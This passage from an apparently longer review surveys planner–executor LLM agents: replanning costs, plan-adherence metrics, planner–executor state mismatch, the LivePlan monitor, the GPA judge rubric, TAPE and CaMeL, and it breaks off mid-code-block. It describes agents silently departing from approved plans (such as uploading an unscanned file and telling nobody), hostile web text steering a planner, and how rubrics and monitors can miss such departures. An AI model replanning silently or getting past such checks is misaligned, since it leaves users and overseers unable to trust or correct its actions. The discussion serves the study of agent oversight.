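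In the second row, adding an untrained planner lowered the trained executors' success by 13 to 19 points. Erdogan and colleagues attribute this to plans that did not fit the websites and confused the executor. Adding a planner is therefore not a safe default, even for developers who care only about performance.

Their error analysis supports the idea that a static plan leaves decisions to the executor. With static plans, the executor did well at opening a given page, sorting a table or posting a comment, but struggled when it had to interpret what it found, such as when picking the most relevant search result. Replanning moved that interpretation to the planner.

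### Twenty steps and twenty approvals

In Plan-and-Act, the planner makes a new plan after seeing the result of each action the executor takes. This is the interleaved loop with a second model added. A plan always exists before the next action, but it lasts for only one turn, like a thought in ReAct. The security argument for a fixed plan no longer applies, because hostile text on a web page can reach the planner and cause it to add a step.

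With the second model, the plan is a separate document that covers the rest of the task, so a reader can see what the agent plans to do later as well as next. The system can also store every version of the plan and compare them.

If an agent makes a new plan before every action and a person must approve each plan, a task of 20 actions needs 20 approvals, which take ten minutes at half a minute each. If each plan has one line for every remaining action, the person reads 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 lines, and most of those lines will be out of date one action later. The successful runs in Erdogan and colleagues' training data averaged eight steps, so even they would need about eight approvals each. Approving each tool call in an ordinary loop would interrupt the person just as often but give them less to read.

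Approving only the first plan is no better, since the agent replaces it after one action. But one of the twenty plans may be well worth reading. In the GitHub task, the second plan names the person the agent is about to follow. In the Lisbon task, a user who saw the chosen fare in a later plan could ask about the refund terms before the agent books it. Replanning at every step creates the boundary between choosing and booking that ReWOO lacks, but it also creates many unnecessary boundaries, and the designer still has to pick the right one.

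Erdogan and colleagues acknowledge that replanning after every action is slow, and they suggest letting the executor decide when it needs a new plan. That would reduce the number of plans but make the executor responsible for noticing when the current one no longer works.

### When planner and executor read the screen differently

Executors can be very bad at noticing that they cannot achieve a sub-goal. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in which the planner sets a sub-goal, the executor pursues it, and the planner steps in again when the executor reports that it has finished or is stuck. In one test, GPT-5.6-sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, acted as the executor and received a sub-goal that it could not achieve. It handed control back in its first response only 0.4% of the time. When the prompt also contained the relevant facts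 about the situation, it did so 94.5% of the time. Random statements in the same format had no such effect.

The cause is what Li and colleagues call state mismatch, in which the planner and the executor interpret the same screen differently. In one case from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, the planner read the position correctly. The executor tried to carry out the plan but misread the upper box as being one column further right. It pushed right twice instead of right and then up, which made the puzzle unsolvable.

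To detect these disagreements, Li and colleagues have each model fill in a short form along with its sub-goal or action. The form has fixed fields, such as an object's identity or whether an action is possible, each with a set list of permitted values. The two models fill it in for the same screen without seeing each other's answers, and ordinary software compares the results. This comparison only looks for contradictions, so it doesn't require the true state.

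Contradictions were common even when the same model was both planner and executor. Working from screenshots, two copies of Claude Opus 5 disagreed at 26.5% of handovers, and two copies of GPT-5.6-sol at 41.6%. When they worked from text descriptions instead, the rates fell to 9.6% and 2.5%. For every model tested on screenshots, the planner and executor differed from each other more than either differed from itself when asked repeatedly, so random variation in the models' answers does not account for the disagreement.

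Li and colleagues found at least one mismatch in 85% of the failed runs they analysed, while the executor departed from its sub-goal in only 31%. The 85% figure alone does not prove that mismatches cause failures, because they also appeared in 83% of the runs where the executor followed every sub-goal. An experiment that gave both models the true state provides better evidence. With GPT-5.6-sol as planner and the related model GPT-5.6-terra as executor, mismatches fell from 61.9% to 7.3% of handovers, and success rose from 47.2% to 84.1%.

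True states are rarely available outside games, so the proposed method, ConPAct, has the models resolve their disagreements themselves. When their forms conflict, the system pauses all actions and sends both models the disputed fields with both answers. The models discuss these fields, look at the screen again and revise their forms, and if necessary the sub-goal or the action. The run resumes when the forms agree or the discussion reaches a set limit. On MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with written instructions, the success rate rose from 38.6% to 54.4% for the same pair of models. On Sokoban, four pairs of models gained between 3.7 and 11.5 percentage points.

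In one Sokoban test, the method resolved 98% of disagreements when both models reconsidered, but only 38% when the executor alone had to. The benefit was much smaller on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, where the method's success rate was about one percentage point above the better of two baselines, a ReAct agent and a standard planner–executor agent. The two models can also agree on a wrong answer. Even after Li and colleagues trained some models on examples of such discussions, 78% to 94% of final answers on Sokoban were both shared and correct, depending on the models.

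Better obedience cannot fix this problem for a person who approves plans, because the approval rests on the planner's description of the situation, while the executor acts on its own description. A flight-booking form could include a field for the type of refund, with the values "cash", "voucher" and "none", and a conflict there would be an excellent reason to stop and ask the user. But somebody would have to add that field before the search.

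### Three kinds of departure

An executor that takes an action that is not in the plan may only be filling a gap, making a choice that a step left open. The plan still describes what happened accurately. Gap-filling is easy to confuse with declared replanning, where the planner issues a new plan first, and with silent replanning, where the executor breaks or skips part of the current plan without telling anyone.

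*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that has to scan a file and check an authorisation before uploading the file, but the scanning service is down. The agent could use a different scanner or upload the file without a scan. Either way, the file arrives and the task looks complete. How to classify either change depends on both the wording of the plan and what the agent did.

| Step in the plan | What happens when the scanner fails | Kind of departure |
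|---|---|---|
| "Scan the file" | The executor uses another scanner | Filling a gap |
| "Scan the file with scanner A" | The planner issues a new plan that names scanner B | Declared replanning |
| "Scan the file with scanner A" | The executor uses scanner B and tells nobody | Silent replanning |
| Either wording | The executor uploads the file unscanned and tells nobody | Silent replanning |

The third row is probably harmless and the fourth is not, although both have the same label. Silent replanning can even improve the work. In the factory Schmidt describes, the kanban system sometimes ordered parts nobody would need for months. A fork-lift driver who had heard about a rush order would keep the card for such parts in a back pocket for a while. When managers found out, they were delighted, and the chief executive said the firm would otherwise have gone bankrupt. But the drivers knew the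 factory well, and the managers did eventually hear about it. The case for giving language-model agents such discretion is weaker. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) made functions unavailable in the middle of tasks that could still be solved another way, and found that agents struggled to form and carry out backup plans.

When an agent declares a change of plan, people need a record of it that they can use. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) proposes that a plan should stay fixed while it runs, and that any change to its structure should create a new numbered version. Otherwise, a developer investigating a failure cannot tell whether the original plan or a later change was at fault. The evidence for this is modest. A reading of bug reports from 70 software projects suggested that developers could reconstruct events more reliably when the system kept old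 versions. Bardram (1997), in *Plans as Situated Action*, describes a shorter kind of record used in hospitals, which starts from the standard treatment for a disease and notes only where the patient's treatment differed. An agent's log could present changes to an approved plan in the same way, so that people would not have to read most of the 210 lines.

Studies of plan adherence can easily mix the three kinds. The scoring guide that Oota and colleagues used deals with one part of the problem. If an executor openly revises the remaining steps, the judge compares its actions with the revised plan. The judge may not assume that a step took place just because the task succeeded. An executor therefore loses marks for an unscanned upload but not for declared replanning. The guide does not require anyone to approve the revision, so an agent can score full marks after replacing the plan that a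 user agreed to.

Gap-filling is harder to handle because the adherence score depends on how much detail the planner wrote down. An executor told to "book a suitable flight" can hardly fail to follow its plan, while one given an exact fare, seat and payment method can depart from it in several ways. A high score may therefore reflect a faithful executor or a plan that specified very little.

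## How closely executors follow a plan given as text

Researchers can hold the amount of detail in a plan constant by giving every agent the same plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) did this in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent. SWE-agent is an interleaved loop in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands to fix a software bug. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues from real software projects. An agent solves an issue if its changes pass the project's tests.

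SWE-agent's default plan has four phases:

- Navigation: find and read the files that the issue concerns.
- Reproduction: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
- Patch: edit the code to fix the bug.
- Validation: run that test again and write further tests of the patch.

SWE-agent's developers wrote this plan once, for all issues, and put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every task. SWE-agent cannot enforce the plan. No planner adapted it to the bug at hand, and no person approved it, so the results show how well models follow a general procedure. Models might follow a plan more closely if they were told that a user had approved it, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. Oota and colleagues found that models do not always follow a plan written for the particular task either.

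The four models, all from 2025 or earlier, were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a coding model from Mistral. Liu and colleagues tested each model under eight settings: the standard plan, no plan, and six variations on the standard plan. They ran the standard plan three times to see how much the results varied by chance.

### How the score works

Software first translates each run into a string of letters, with N for navigation, R for reproduction, P for patching and V for validation. The string NR<sub>2</sub>PV<sub>3</sub>PV describes an agent that navigated for one step, worked on reproduction for two, patched for one, validated for three, then patched and validated for one step each. Three formulas compare each string with the plan. Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan, *m* the number of phases in it, and *S* the set of phases that occur in the run.

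Phase compliance is the share of planned phases that occur at all:

*PPC* = |Φ ∩ *S*| / |Φ|

Order compliance is the share of planned phases that occur in the right relative order:

*POC* = LIS(*i*<sub>1</sub>, …, *i<sub>m</sub>*) / *m*

Here *i<sub>k</sub>* is the step at which the plan's *k*-th phase first occurs. LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence of these steps, which is the size of the largest set of phases that first occur in the plan's order.

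Phase fidelity falls when the agent does kinds of work that the plan does not mention:

*PPF* = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ *S*|

Plan compliance, the overall score, is the geometric mean of the three:

*PC* = (*PPC* × *POC* × *PPF*)<sup>1/3</sup>

In one of the published runs, the agent spent steps 1 to 4 on reproduction and steps 5 to 7 on navigation, first patched at step 8 and first validated at step 10. The plan put navigation before reproduction, so in plan order the four phases began at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. A longest increasing subsequence, such as 1, 8, 10, contains three of these four numbers, so order compliance is 3/4. Because the agent covered every phase and added none, the other two components are both 1. Plan compliance is the geometric mean of the three components, (1 × 0.75 × 1)<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 0.91.

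In another run, the agent also failed to fix its bug. It navigated for three steps, edited the code at step 4 and submitted the result. It covered two of the four phases, so phase compliance is 0.5. Order compliance is also 0.5, because missing phases count as out of order. With no unplanned phases, the score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 0.63.

Skipping a phase lowers two of the three components. Leaving out one phase of four gives a score of 0.83, while adding one unplanned phase gives 0.93. This weighting is reasonable if missing tests are a bigger concern than extra ones. But all phases count equally, so an agent scores 0.83 whether it skips reproduction or submits a patch without validating it.

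The order formula also uses only the first occurrence of each phase, so agents can return to earlier phases, as programmers often do, without lowering their score. But an agent can also go through all four phases, edit the code again, submit it without another test and still score 1.

### Compliance by model

The table gives results under the standard plan. It leaves out three very hard issues that no model solved in any setting.

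| Model | Issues solved | Mean compliance, solved issues | Mean compliance, unsolved issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Devstral-small followed the plan more closely than its score of 0.92 suggests. On solved issues, its phase and order compliance were both 0.99, and its fidelity was 0.80, the value that one unplanned phase produces. The extra phase was usually running the project's existing tests, a sensible step that the standard plan does not mention. GPT-5 mini also did this, but on average it covered only about three of the four planned phases. All the models except Devstral-small tended to skip reproduction, and the DeepSeek models often started it before navigation.

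Compliance and success were only loosely related. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 had significantly higher compliance on the issues they solved, but only by 0.02 and 0.04. DeepSeek-V3's compliance was also higher on solved issues, but the difference could easily be chance. GPT-5 mini's was lower, though that difference was not statistically significant either. Even a reliable difference would not prove that following the plan helps, because an agent that gets stuck while patching may never reach validation, which would lower its compliance.

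Small differences in success are weak evidence. Over three runs with the same plan, the outcome changed on about a fifth of issues for GPT-5 mini and about two fifths for DeepSeek-R1, so Liu and colleagues repeated their comparisons on the issues with stable outcomes. The compliance scores barely changed.

### Removing, adding and reordering phases

An agent whose actions match the standard plan may be following it, or may work that way by default. Changing the plan helps to distinguish the two. If the agent's actions stay the same, it is more likely that the agent works that way by default.

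DeepSeek-V3 and Devstral-small reacted differently. The scores below are mean plan compliance on solved issues, measured against whichever plan the agent received.

| Plan in the prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | Devstral-small |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Reproduction left out | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Validation left out | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Existing tests added at start and end | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Summary of changes added at end | 0.81 | 0.92 |
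| Patch moved before reproduction | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Standard, repeated every five steps | 0.85 | 0.92 |

When the plan left out reproduction, both models' scores fell, for opposite reasons. Devstral-small covered every remaining phase but also kept reproducing bugs, which cut its fidelity to 0.53. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing but covered only about two of the three remaining phases. An agent that adds phases and one that skips them can therefore have nearly the same overall score, so the component scores are more informative than their mean.

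With the shorter plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently than with no plan, and they solved notably fewer issues than with the standard plan. GPT-5 mini's performance dropped more when the plan left out validation, which the model normally uses to catch and correct bad patches. Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad plan is worse than no plan. Omitting a useful step from the plan seems to make a model less likely to take that step.

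Adding steps to the plan gave mixed results. A summary step at the end made little difference for three of the models, since the repair was already finished by then. When the plan began with running the project's existing tests, DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer issues and complied with the plan far less. Liu and colleagues suggest that the long test output led it to focus on setting up the test environment instead of fixing the bug. Devstral-small also ran the existing tests, but it navigated the code first, contrary to the plan.

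The reordered plan put patching before writing a reproduction test. Devstral-small still mostly reproduced the bug first. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from navigation to patching, and it solved 196 issues, up from 191. On the issues with stable outcomes, its success rate went from 38.3% to 38%, so the gain was probably noise.

DeepSeek-R1's results in these experiments are hard to interpret. In 349 runs with reproduction removed and 413 with a summary added, it wrote tool calls as plain text, which SWE-agent could not run. A summary at the end of a task is very unlikely to have made bug-fixing so much harder, so these failures are probably better evidence of the model's trouble with SWE-agent's format than of how closely it follows a plan.

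### Why agents depart from the plan

Habits from training are the best-supported of the causes that Liu and colleagues propose. With no plan in the prompt, Devstral-small still went through the four standard phases in most runs. GPT-5 mini did much the same but often left out reproduction. The DeepSeek models mostly navigated and patched, without reproduction or validation. When given the standard plan, each model tended to skip or add phases in ways that resembled its behaviour without a plan. The experiments establish that these habits exist. It is plausible that the habits come from training, but nobody checked this against the training data.

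Another proposed cause is a crowded context. As a run goes on, error messages, file contents and earlier reasoning pile up after the plan, and language models use distant text less reliably. Liu and colleagues tested this by repeating the plan every five steps. All four models solved more issues, but compliance rose by only 0.02 for DeepSeek-V3, hardly changed for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, and fell from 0.72 to 0.42 for DeepSeek-R1 on unsolved issues. The reminders may have helped mainly by bringing agents back to the task, for instance when they had begun to explore unrelated directories. If agents still depart from the plan when it is repeated, forgetting it cannot explain most of the departures.

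The interleaved loop may also contribute, because the best response to the latest tool result may differ from the one the plan calls for. Another suggested cause is that DeepSeek-R1's training rewarded short-term results too heavily. Both conjectures are reasonable, but none of the eight settings isolates either one.

Liu and colleagues also suspected that models had memorised some of the benchmark, whose issues and solutions are public. An agent that has memorised a fix has little need to reproduce the bug. They repeated the experiments on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark designed to overlap less with training data. Plan compliance was 13% lower on average across the models and settings. Agents, especially the DeepSeek models, spent much of their effort repeatedly navigating and patching without reaching validation.

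This result is weaker evidence than the rest of the study. SWE-bench Pro has 266 Python issues, but the models solved so few that Liu and colleagues kept only the 31 that at least one model could solve under the standard plan. The new issues were also both harder and less familiar, so the drop cannot show whether memorisation had inflated the earlier scores.

### Catching a skipped phase during the run

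*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, covers far more of SWE-bench Pro. It introduces LivePlan, a monitor for SWE-agent that checks each action against fixed rules before it runs. The rules detect when an agent is about to patch before locating the bug, finish without a patch, or submit without validating. They also detect repeated actions and long stretches in one phase. If an agent is about to break the plan, LivePlan blocks the action and sends back advice. After five blocks in a row, it lets the action through.

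The monitor detected an attempt to break the plan in 81% of DeepSeek-V3's runs on SWE-bench Pro, 44% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 2% of those by MiniMax-M2.5, a newer coding model. MiniMax-M2.5 solved by far the most issues of the three. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and MiniMax-M2.5's rate was 6% on the easier benchmark, but strong models may try to break the plan less often than weak ones.

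With LivePlan, the share of SWE-bench Pro issues solved rose from 22% to 34% for DeepSeek-V3, from 13% to 28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 52.5% to 58% for MiniMax-M2.5. Compliance also rose, mainly because agents covered more phases in the right order. But most of the gains in issues solved cannot be attributed to compliance, because a stronger model wrote much of the advice. When the monitor sent only prewritten messages, the gains fell to about 2 to 6 percentage points, and some of those messages addressed repetition rather than the plan.

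### When departing from the plan is the better choice

GPT-5 mini's results suggest that skipping steps can be sensible. On easy issues, where the issue report often gives the bug's location, it frequently went straight from navigation to patching. Its mean compliance was 0.75 on the easy issues it solved and 0.81 on those it did not. On hard issues, compliance was higher when it solved the issue (0.83) than when it did not (0.68). This resembles how a competent programmer takes shortcuts on small jobs and follows the procedure on large ones, though hard issues are a small part of the benchmark.

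The plan sometimes caused the failure. Without a plan, each model consistently solved 4 to 16 issues that it failed to solve with the standard plan. When told to reproduce these bugs, the models wrote faulty tests and then kept changing their patches to pass those tests. Without the instruction, they skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues find this somewhat alarming, since a model that gets the right answer without testing may have seen the answer before.

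More specific plans can do more harm than generic ones. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering* compares LivePlan with SAGE, a method in which a stronger model reads the log of a finished attempt and writes a new plan for a second attempt. In one case, the new plan called for Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a component in a file that did not exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and stopped without producing a patch, although it had solved the same issue under the generic plan. Across SWE-bench Pro, SAGE's plans raised success for Gemini 2.5 Flash by 5 points but lowered it for the other two models by 2 to 3.

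Another case from the same comparison shows the opposite problem. LivePlan's adviser correctly named all five changes that an issue required. MiniMax-M2.5 made some of them, but later reversed one that it wrongly judged to be a mistake and submitted an incomplete patch. Departing from instructions helps only if the executor can tell which ones are wrong.

Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as a signal that might trigger a reminder or a revised plan, rather than simply maximising it. This is good advice for a plan that nobody has approved. But if a user agreed to a repair because the plan included a test, skipping the test removes the reason for the agreement, even if the patch is correct. An executor with a good reason to skip the test could request a new plan and so declare the change. SWE-agent has no separate planner, so it can only follow the plan or depart from it.

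### The Goal-Plan-Action rubric

The phase formulas leave out an agent's reasons, but the Goal-Plan-Action rubric in *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) takes them into account. It divides the evaluation of an agent's log among several judges, each a language model with its own instructions. The plan-quality judge assesses the plan and must ignore whether the agent followed it. The plan-adherence judge checks whether the agent's actions matched the plan, regardless of the plan's quality. Other judges assess aspects such as tool choice and the efficiency of the run.

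The adherence judge first finds the plan and any later replacements in the log. If there is no labelled plan, it may use other visible planning text, but it must not reconstruct a plan from the agent's actions, because such a plan would automatically match them. It then lists where the agent departed from each plan before the next one begins, and gives a score from 0 to 3.

An agent gets full marks only if it completed every step and skipped, reordered or changed nothing "without explicit reasoning". Departures are acceptable if the agent justified them and they resulted from unforeseen external factors, such as a tool that stopped working. If the agent wrote a new plan, it must have followed that plan exactly. An agent gets a middle score for minor departures with a plausible explanation, even if the judge has to infer the explanation from context. It scores 0 if it omitted or replaced several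 steps and made no meaningful attempt to explain why.

The instructions are not entirely consistent, because they also state that omitting a required step always counts as a failure of adherence, whatever its effect on the result. A judge could therefore justify either full marks or a deduction for a well-explained omission.

Jia and colleagues tested the judges on 117 logs from an open-source research agent, in which a manager writes a plan and delegates parts of it to a search agent. The search agent writes its own plan, makes up to four tool calls and then plans again. Human experts had already marked the errors in these logs. Two of the marked errors are good examples of silent replanning:

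- A plan began by locating a climate report with the search agent. The system instead tried to open a file whose name it had made up.
- A search agent planned to check every page of a list of papers for two words. It gave its final answer without finishing the check.

The adherence judge, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, agreed well with human scorers, with a correlation of 0.92 on the 59 logs held back for testing. When Jia and colleagues merged the two middle scores into one, judge and human agreed on 86.4% of logs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. The judge also gave similar scores when run repeatedly on the same logs.

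The judge was less reliable at identifying individual errors. It caught 58 of the 65 adherence errors that people had marked in the test logs, but only 52% of the errors it flagged matched one of those. Jia and colleagues found that some of the unmatched flags were real errors that people had missed. Even so, a person using the judge to look for silent replanning would have to check many flags that might be wrong.

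Across all 117 logs, the experts rated 74% of this agent's plan-adherence errors as high-impact, compared with 47% of its errors overall. The experts were marking errors and had no reason to record harmless shortcuts, so the 74% figure does not apply to all departures from the plan.

### What the two measures reveal about silent replanning

The example of the flight to Lisbon helps show how the measures differ. The phase scores in the table compare each run with the original four-step plan (search, filter, choose, book).

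| What happens | Phase score | Goal-Plan-Action rubric |
|---|---|---|
| The executor skips the filter and gives no reason | 0.83 | Loses marks |
| The executor skips the filter and notes that the tool is down | 0.83 | May get full marks |
| The planner issues a new plan without the filter, and the executor follows it | 0.83 | Can get full marks |
| The executor completes all four steps but books the 360-euro fare instead of the approved 385-euro fare | 1 | Loses marks only if the plan in the log names the fare |

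The phase score is the same in the first three rows, although only the first is a clear case of silent replanning. The formulas can detect that a step is missing, but not whether anyone declared the change. The last row also gets full marks, even though the user receives the wrong ticket. In software tasks, the formulas can confirm that an agent patched something, but not that it made the agreed change. They take little compute and always give the same result for the same run, so LivePlan can apply similar checks before every action.

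The rubric comes much closer to separating declared from silent changes, but it accepts an explanation that appears anywhere in the log. An executor could write to itself that the filter is unavailable, skip it and book a fare, and the judge might consider this justified even though the user hears nothing until the ticket arrives. The judge also relies largely on the executor's own account of why it changed course. The rubric does not cover whether the explanation reached a person before the action ran, so an auditor who cares about approval would need to add that check.

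Both measures require a plan to compare with. Jia and colleagues did not use the adherence judge on their coding agent's logs because the agent had not logged its high-level plan. Liu and colleagues could score their coding agents only because the plan was in the prompt.

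## Executors that are forced to follow the plan

Liu and colleagues studied bug-fixing agents that had a plan in the prompt but were free to ignore it. An enforced plan removes that freedom, so executors should no longer skip or reorder steps silently. Oota and colleagues ran the same models with no plan, with a plan as text, and with an executor built for the plan.

### Checking whether the order held

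When there is a plan, the model chooses one of four kinds: predefined, sequential, hierarchical or search. Predefined plans stay fixed, while sequential plans can change after each step. The hierarchical executor splits the task into subgoals, then splits those into smaller jobs for a series of workers. The search executor writes up to four alternative plans and tries each in a fresh copy of the environment. A judge, also a language model, then picks the best attempt.

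The tests covered household tasks in ALFWorld, GitHub issues from SWE-bench Verified, and web tasks from WebArena and Mind2Web, a large collection of tasks on real websites. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B, all with open weights.

Oota and colleagues wrote a program to check whether the ReAct loop kept to the plan in its prompt. The program discards lines of the plan that name no action, then searches the log for an action to match each remaining step. A run passes only if every step has a match and the matches come in the planned order, though other actions may come in between. For example, one plan was to go to the countertop, take a mug, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The executor had to visit two countertops to find the mug, but the run still passed. The program does not check whether an action worked.

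Two people also judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs. The program agreed only weakly with them (Cohen's kappa of 0.31 and 0.34), but they agreed with each other barely more (0.35). The program is therefore about as good as a human judge, but its percentages are rough because people answer the question inconsistently.

The table shows how often the ReAct loop kept the planned order. Each cell gives the lowest and highest figures among the three models.

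| Benchmark | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 53–92% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 62–73% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 33–48% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 66–85% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

These figures differ from the study's own summary in two places. The abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for the first three benchmarks, but Gemma 4 kept the order in only 12.1% of its SWE-bench runs. For WebArena, the text gives 66% to 69% and attributes the high rate to short plans, averaging 3.3 to 3.8 steps. But the averages in the results table are 5.1 to 6.7 steps, no shorter than on SWE-bench, so short plans cannot explain the high rate. The matching rules differ between benchmarks, which may account for some of the gap.

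Longer plans fail more often partly because a single missing step fails the whole run. If every step had the same chance of being carried out, doubling the length of a plan would square its pass rate. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 followed 39% of four- and five-step plans in full, which predicts 15% for plans twice as long. The actual rate was 10%. Results on WebArena and SWE-bench also roughly fit this rule. The pass rate fell much faster only on ALFWorld, so there is little evidence elsewhere that executors become more likely to miss any given step as plans get longer.

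Some departures are also legitimate, because a sequential plan is by definition open to revision. The program, however, compares the actions with the plan's first version. Predefined plans, which the model declares fixed, are a fairer test. DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 wrote enough of them on Mind2Web and SWE-bench to give usable figures, and the generic loop kept the planned order in only 26% to 30% of those runs.

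### The gain from 48% to 92%

In the study, DeepSeek-V4 completed 48% of ALFWorld tasks with the plan as text and 92% with a matching executor. The 92% comes from using the search executor for every task. When the model chose its own executor, as the proposed system is meant to work, success was 72%. The 92% result is also weaker evidence for enforcement than it appears, because the order check does not apply to search, where rival plans have no common order.

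The predefined executor better tests what following a plan contributes. In the table, the first figure is success with the plan as text, and the second is success with the predefined executor.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 48% → 56% | 54% → 55% | 15% → 52% |
| Mind2Web | 3.8% → 4.8% | 3.6% → 3.6% | 4.3% → 14.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 36% → 37% | 22% → 30% | 13% → 25% |
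| WebArena | 47% → 37% | 34% → 36% | 30% → 29% |

The average change across the four benchmarks is about zero for DeepSeek-V4, 3 percentage points for Qwen3.6 and 14 for Gemma 4. Gemma 4 completed only 11% of ALFWorld tasks without a plan, so the generic loop evidently suited it badly. It may have benefited from getting its instructions in small pieces, whether or not it followed them.

The predefined executor may not follow the plan, because its prompt describes each step as "a HINT, not a rigid script" and tells the model to ignore any step that does not match what the task needs. The software guarantees that the model receives the steps in order, but not that it carries them out. Oota and colleagues did not run their order check on these executors, reasoning that the record of when each step was sent already establishes the order.

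Their figures on completed steps show that this guarantee can mean little. Each run was limited to 24 actions. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 completed the whole predefined plan in 1% of runs but solved 37% and 30% of the issues, so nearly all the successful repairs came from unfinished plans. On ALFWorld, the three models completed the whole plan in 54% to 73% of runs.

The search executor also has an advantage unrelated to plans, since it gets several attempts at each task. As a control, Oota and colleagues ran the plain ReAct loop three times and had the same judge pick the best attempt. On ALFWorld, this raised DeepSeek-V4's success from 44% to 53%, compared with 92% for search. Qwen3.6 went from 54% to 66%, compared with 80% for search. Extra attempts therefore explain about a fifth of search's advantage over the plain loop for DeepSeek-V4 and half of it for Qwen3.6. On SWE-bench,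 three attempts with the loop did slightly better than search. (These figures come from the results table, which gives somewhat different gaps from the main text.)

The remaining advantage probably comes from the variety of the plans, because the search executor's prompt also describes each plan as a hint. The advantage also depends on being able to start again with another plan, which an agent can do after moving a simulated mug but not after buying a plane ticket.

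The models were not good at choosing an executor, either. Shuffling their choices at random among the tasks would have produced about the same success. Success was also hard to predict from the plan, at least for the language model that judged it. On ALFWorld, the correlation between the judge's score for the plan and success at the task never exceeded 0.18.

### Blocking every other action: TAPE

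*TAPE* (Jeong, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested enforcement more directly. In its system, a language model writes several plans, each a chain of actions and the states it expects them to produce. The system merges matching states to combine the plans into a graph of possible paths. A solver, a conventional optimisation program, then picks the path with the best predicted score within the budget.

The system carries out the path with constrained decoding, which blocks the language model from writing any token that does not belong to the prescribed tool call. The model still writes the call but cannot write a different one. After each action, the system compares the new state with the predicted one. If they differ, it discards the path, has the model write new plans and runs the solver again, which is declared replanning.

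Jeong and colleagues tested this on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, where one bad push can make the goal unreachable. With GPT-4.1 mini, the full system solved 46% of puzzles. When the solver's path was only a hint in the prompt, with everything else unchanged, success fell to 36%. This compares an enforced plan with an advisory one much more cleanly than the ALFWorld result does, but each figure is uncertain by about 5 points, so the difference is not conclusive.

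An exact Sokoban solver made it possible to distinguish bad plans from unfaithful execution. The first two numeric columns give error rates across puzzle states.

| Agent | Planned a move that loses the puzzle | Made a different move from the planned one | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct loop | 50.7% | 8.3% | 5% |
| Plan in the prompt | 47.7% | 4.7% | 17% |
| TAPE | 36.7% | 0% | 46% |

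Constrained decoding removed unfaithful execution entirely, but more than a third of the planned moves were still losing ones. A simplified version of the mathematics in *TAPE* shows why this matters. Let *ε<sub>p</sub>* be the chance that a planned move loses the puzzle and *ε<sub>s</sub>* the chance that the executor makes a different move. Suppose that any departure from a good plan is fatal and that no departure rescues a bad one. The chance of getting through *T* steps is then at most

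*U* = [(1 − *ε<sub>p</sub>*)(1 − *ε<sub>s</sub>*)]<sup>*T*</sup>

If both error rates are 5% and the task takes 20 steps, the limit is 13%. An executor that always follows the plan raises it to 36%, and only better plans can raise it further. The solver is meant to improve the plans by choosing among several candidate moves. If *d* candidates fail independently, the chance that all of them are bad is *ε<sub>p</sub><sup>d</sup>*, so two candidates per step would raise the limit to 95%. But one model writes all the plans, so its mistakes are unlikely to be independent. The measured rate of bad plans fell only from 47.7% to 36.7%, whereas two independent candidates in every state would have reduced it to about 23%.

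The full formula in *TAPE* also includes a term for runs that succeed because the executor happens to depart from a bad plan, which enforcing the plan prevents. When the plan is wrong, the system carries out the wrong move exactly, and it replans only if the result differs from the prediction. Without replanning, success fell from 46% to 38%, so a forced executor needs a way to recover from bad plans. The design does not require a person to approve the new path.

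In this test, enforcement raised task success, but it required extra model calls and a solver suited to the task. Sokoban also has only a few possible moves, so a plan can name each action exactly. A plan for booking a flight cannot include the ticket number before the search, which is why ReWOO uses placeholders.

### Plans as programs: CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 system designed to protect agents from hostile instructions in the data they read, enforces plans that contain such unknown values. Simon Willison, a programmer and widely read blogger, illustrates it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send Bob a reminder. One language model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email, uses a second, "quarantined" model to find the address, and passes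 the answer to the tool that sends email. The quarantined model's answer must have the form of an email address.

The Lisbon booking could look like this in a similar style, with invented tools:

```
fares = search_fares("Vienna", "Lisbon", max_price=400)
refundable = []
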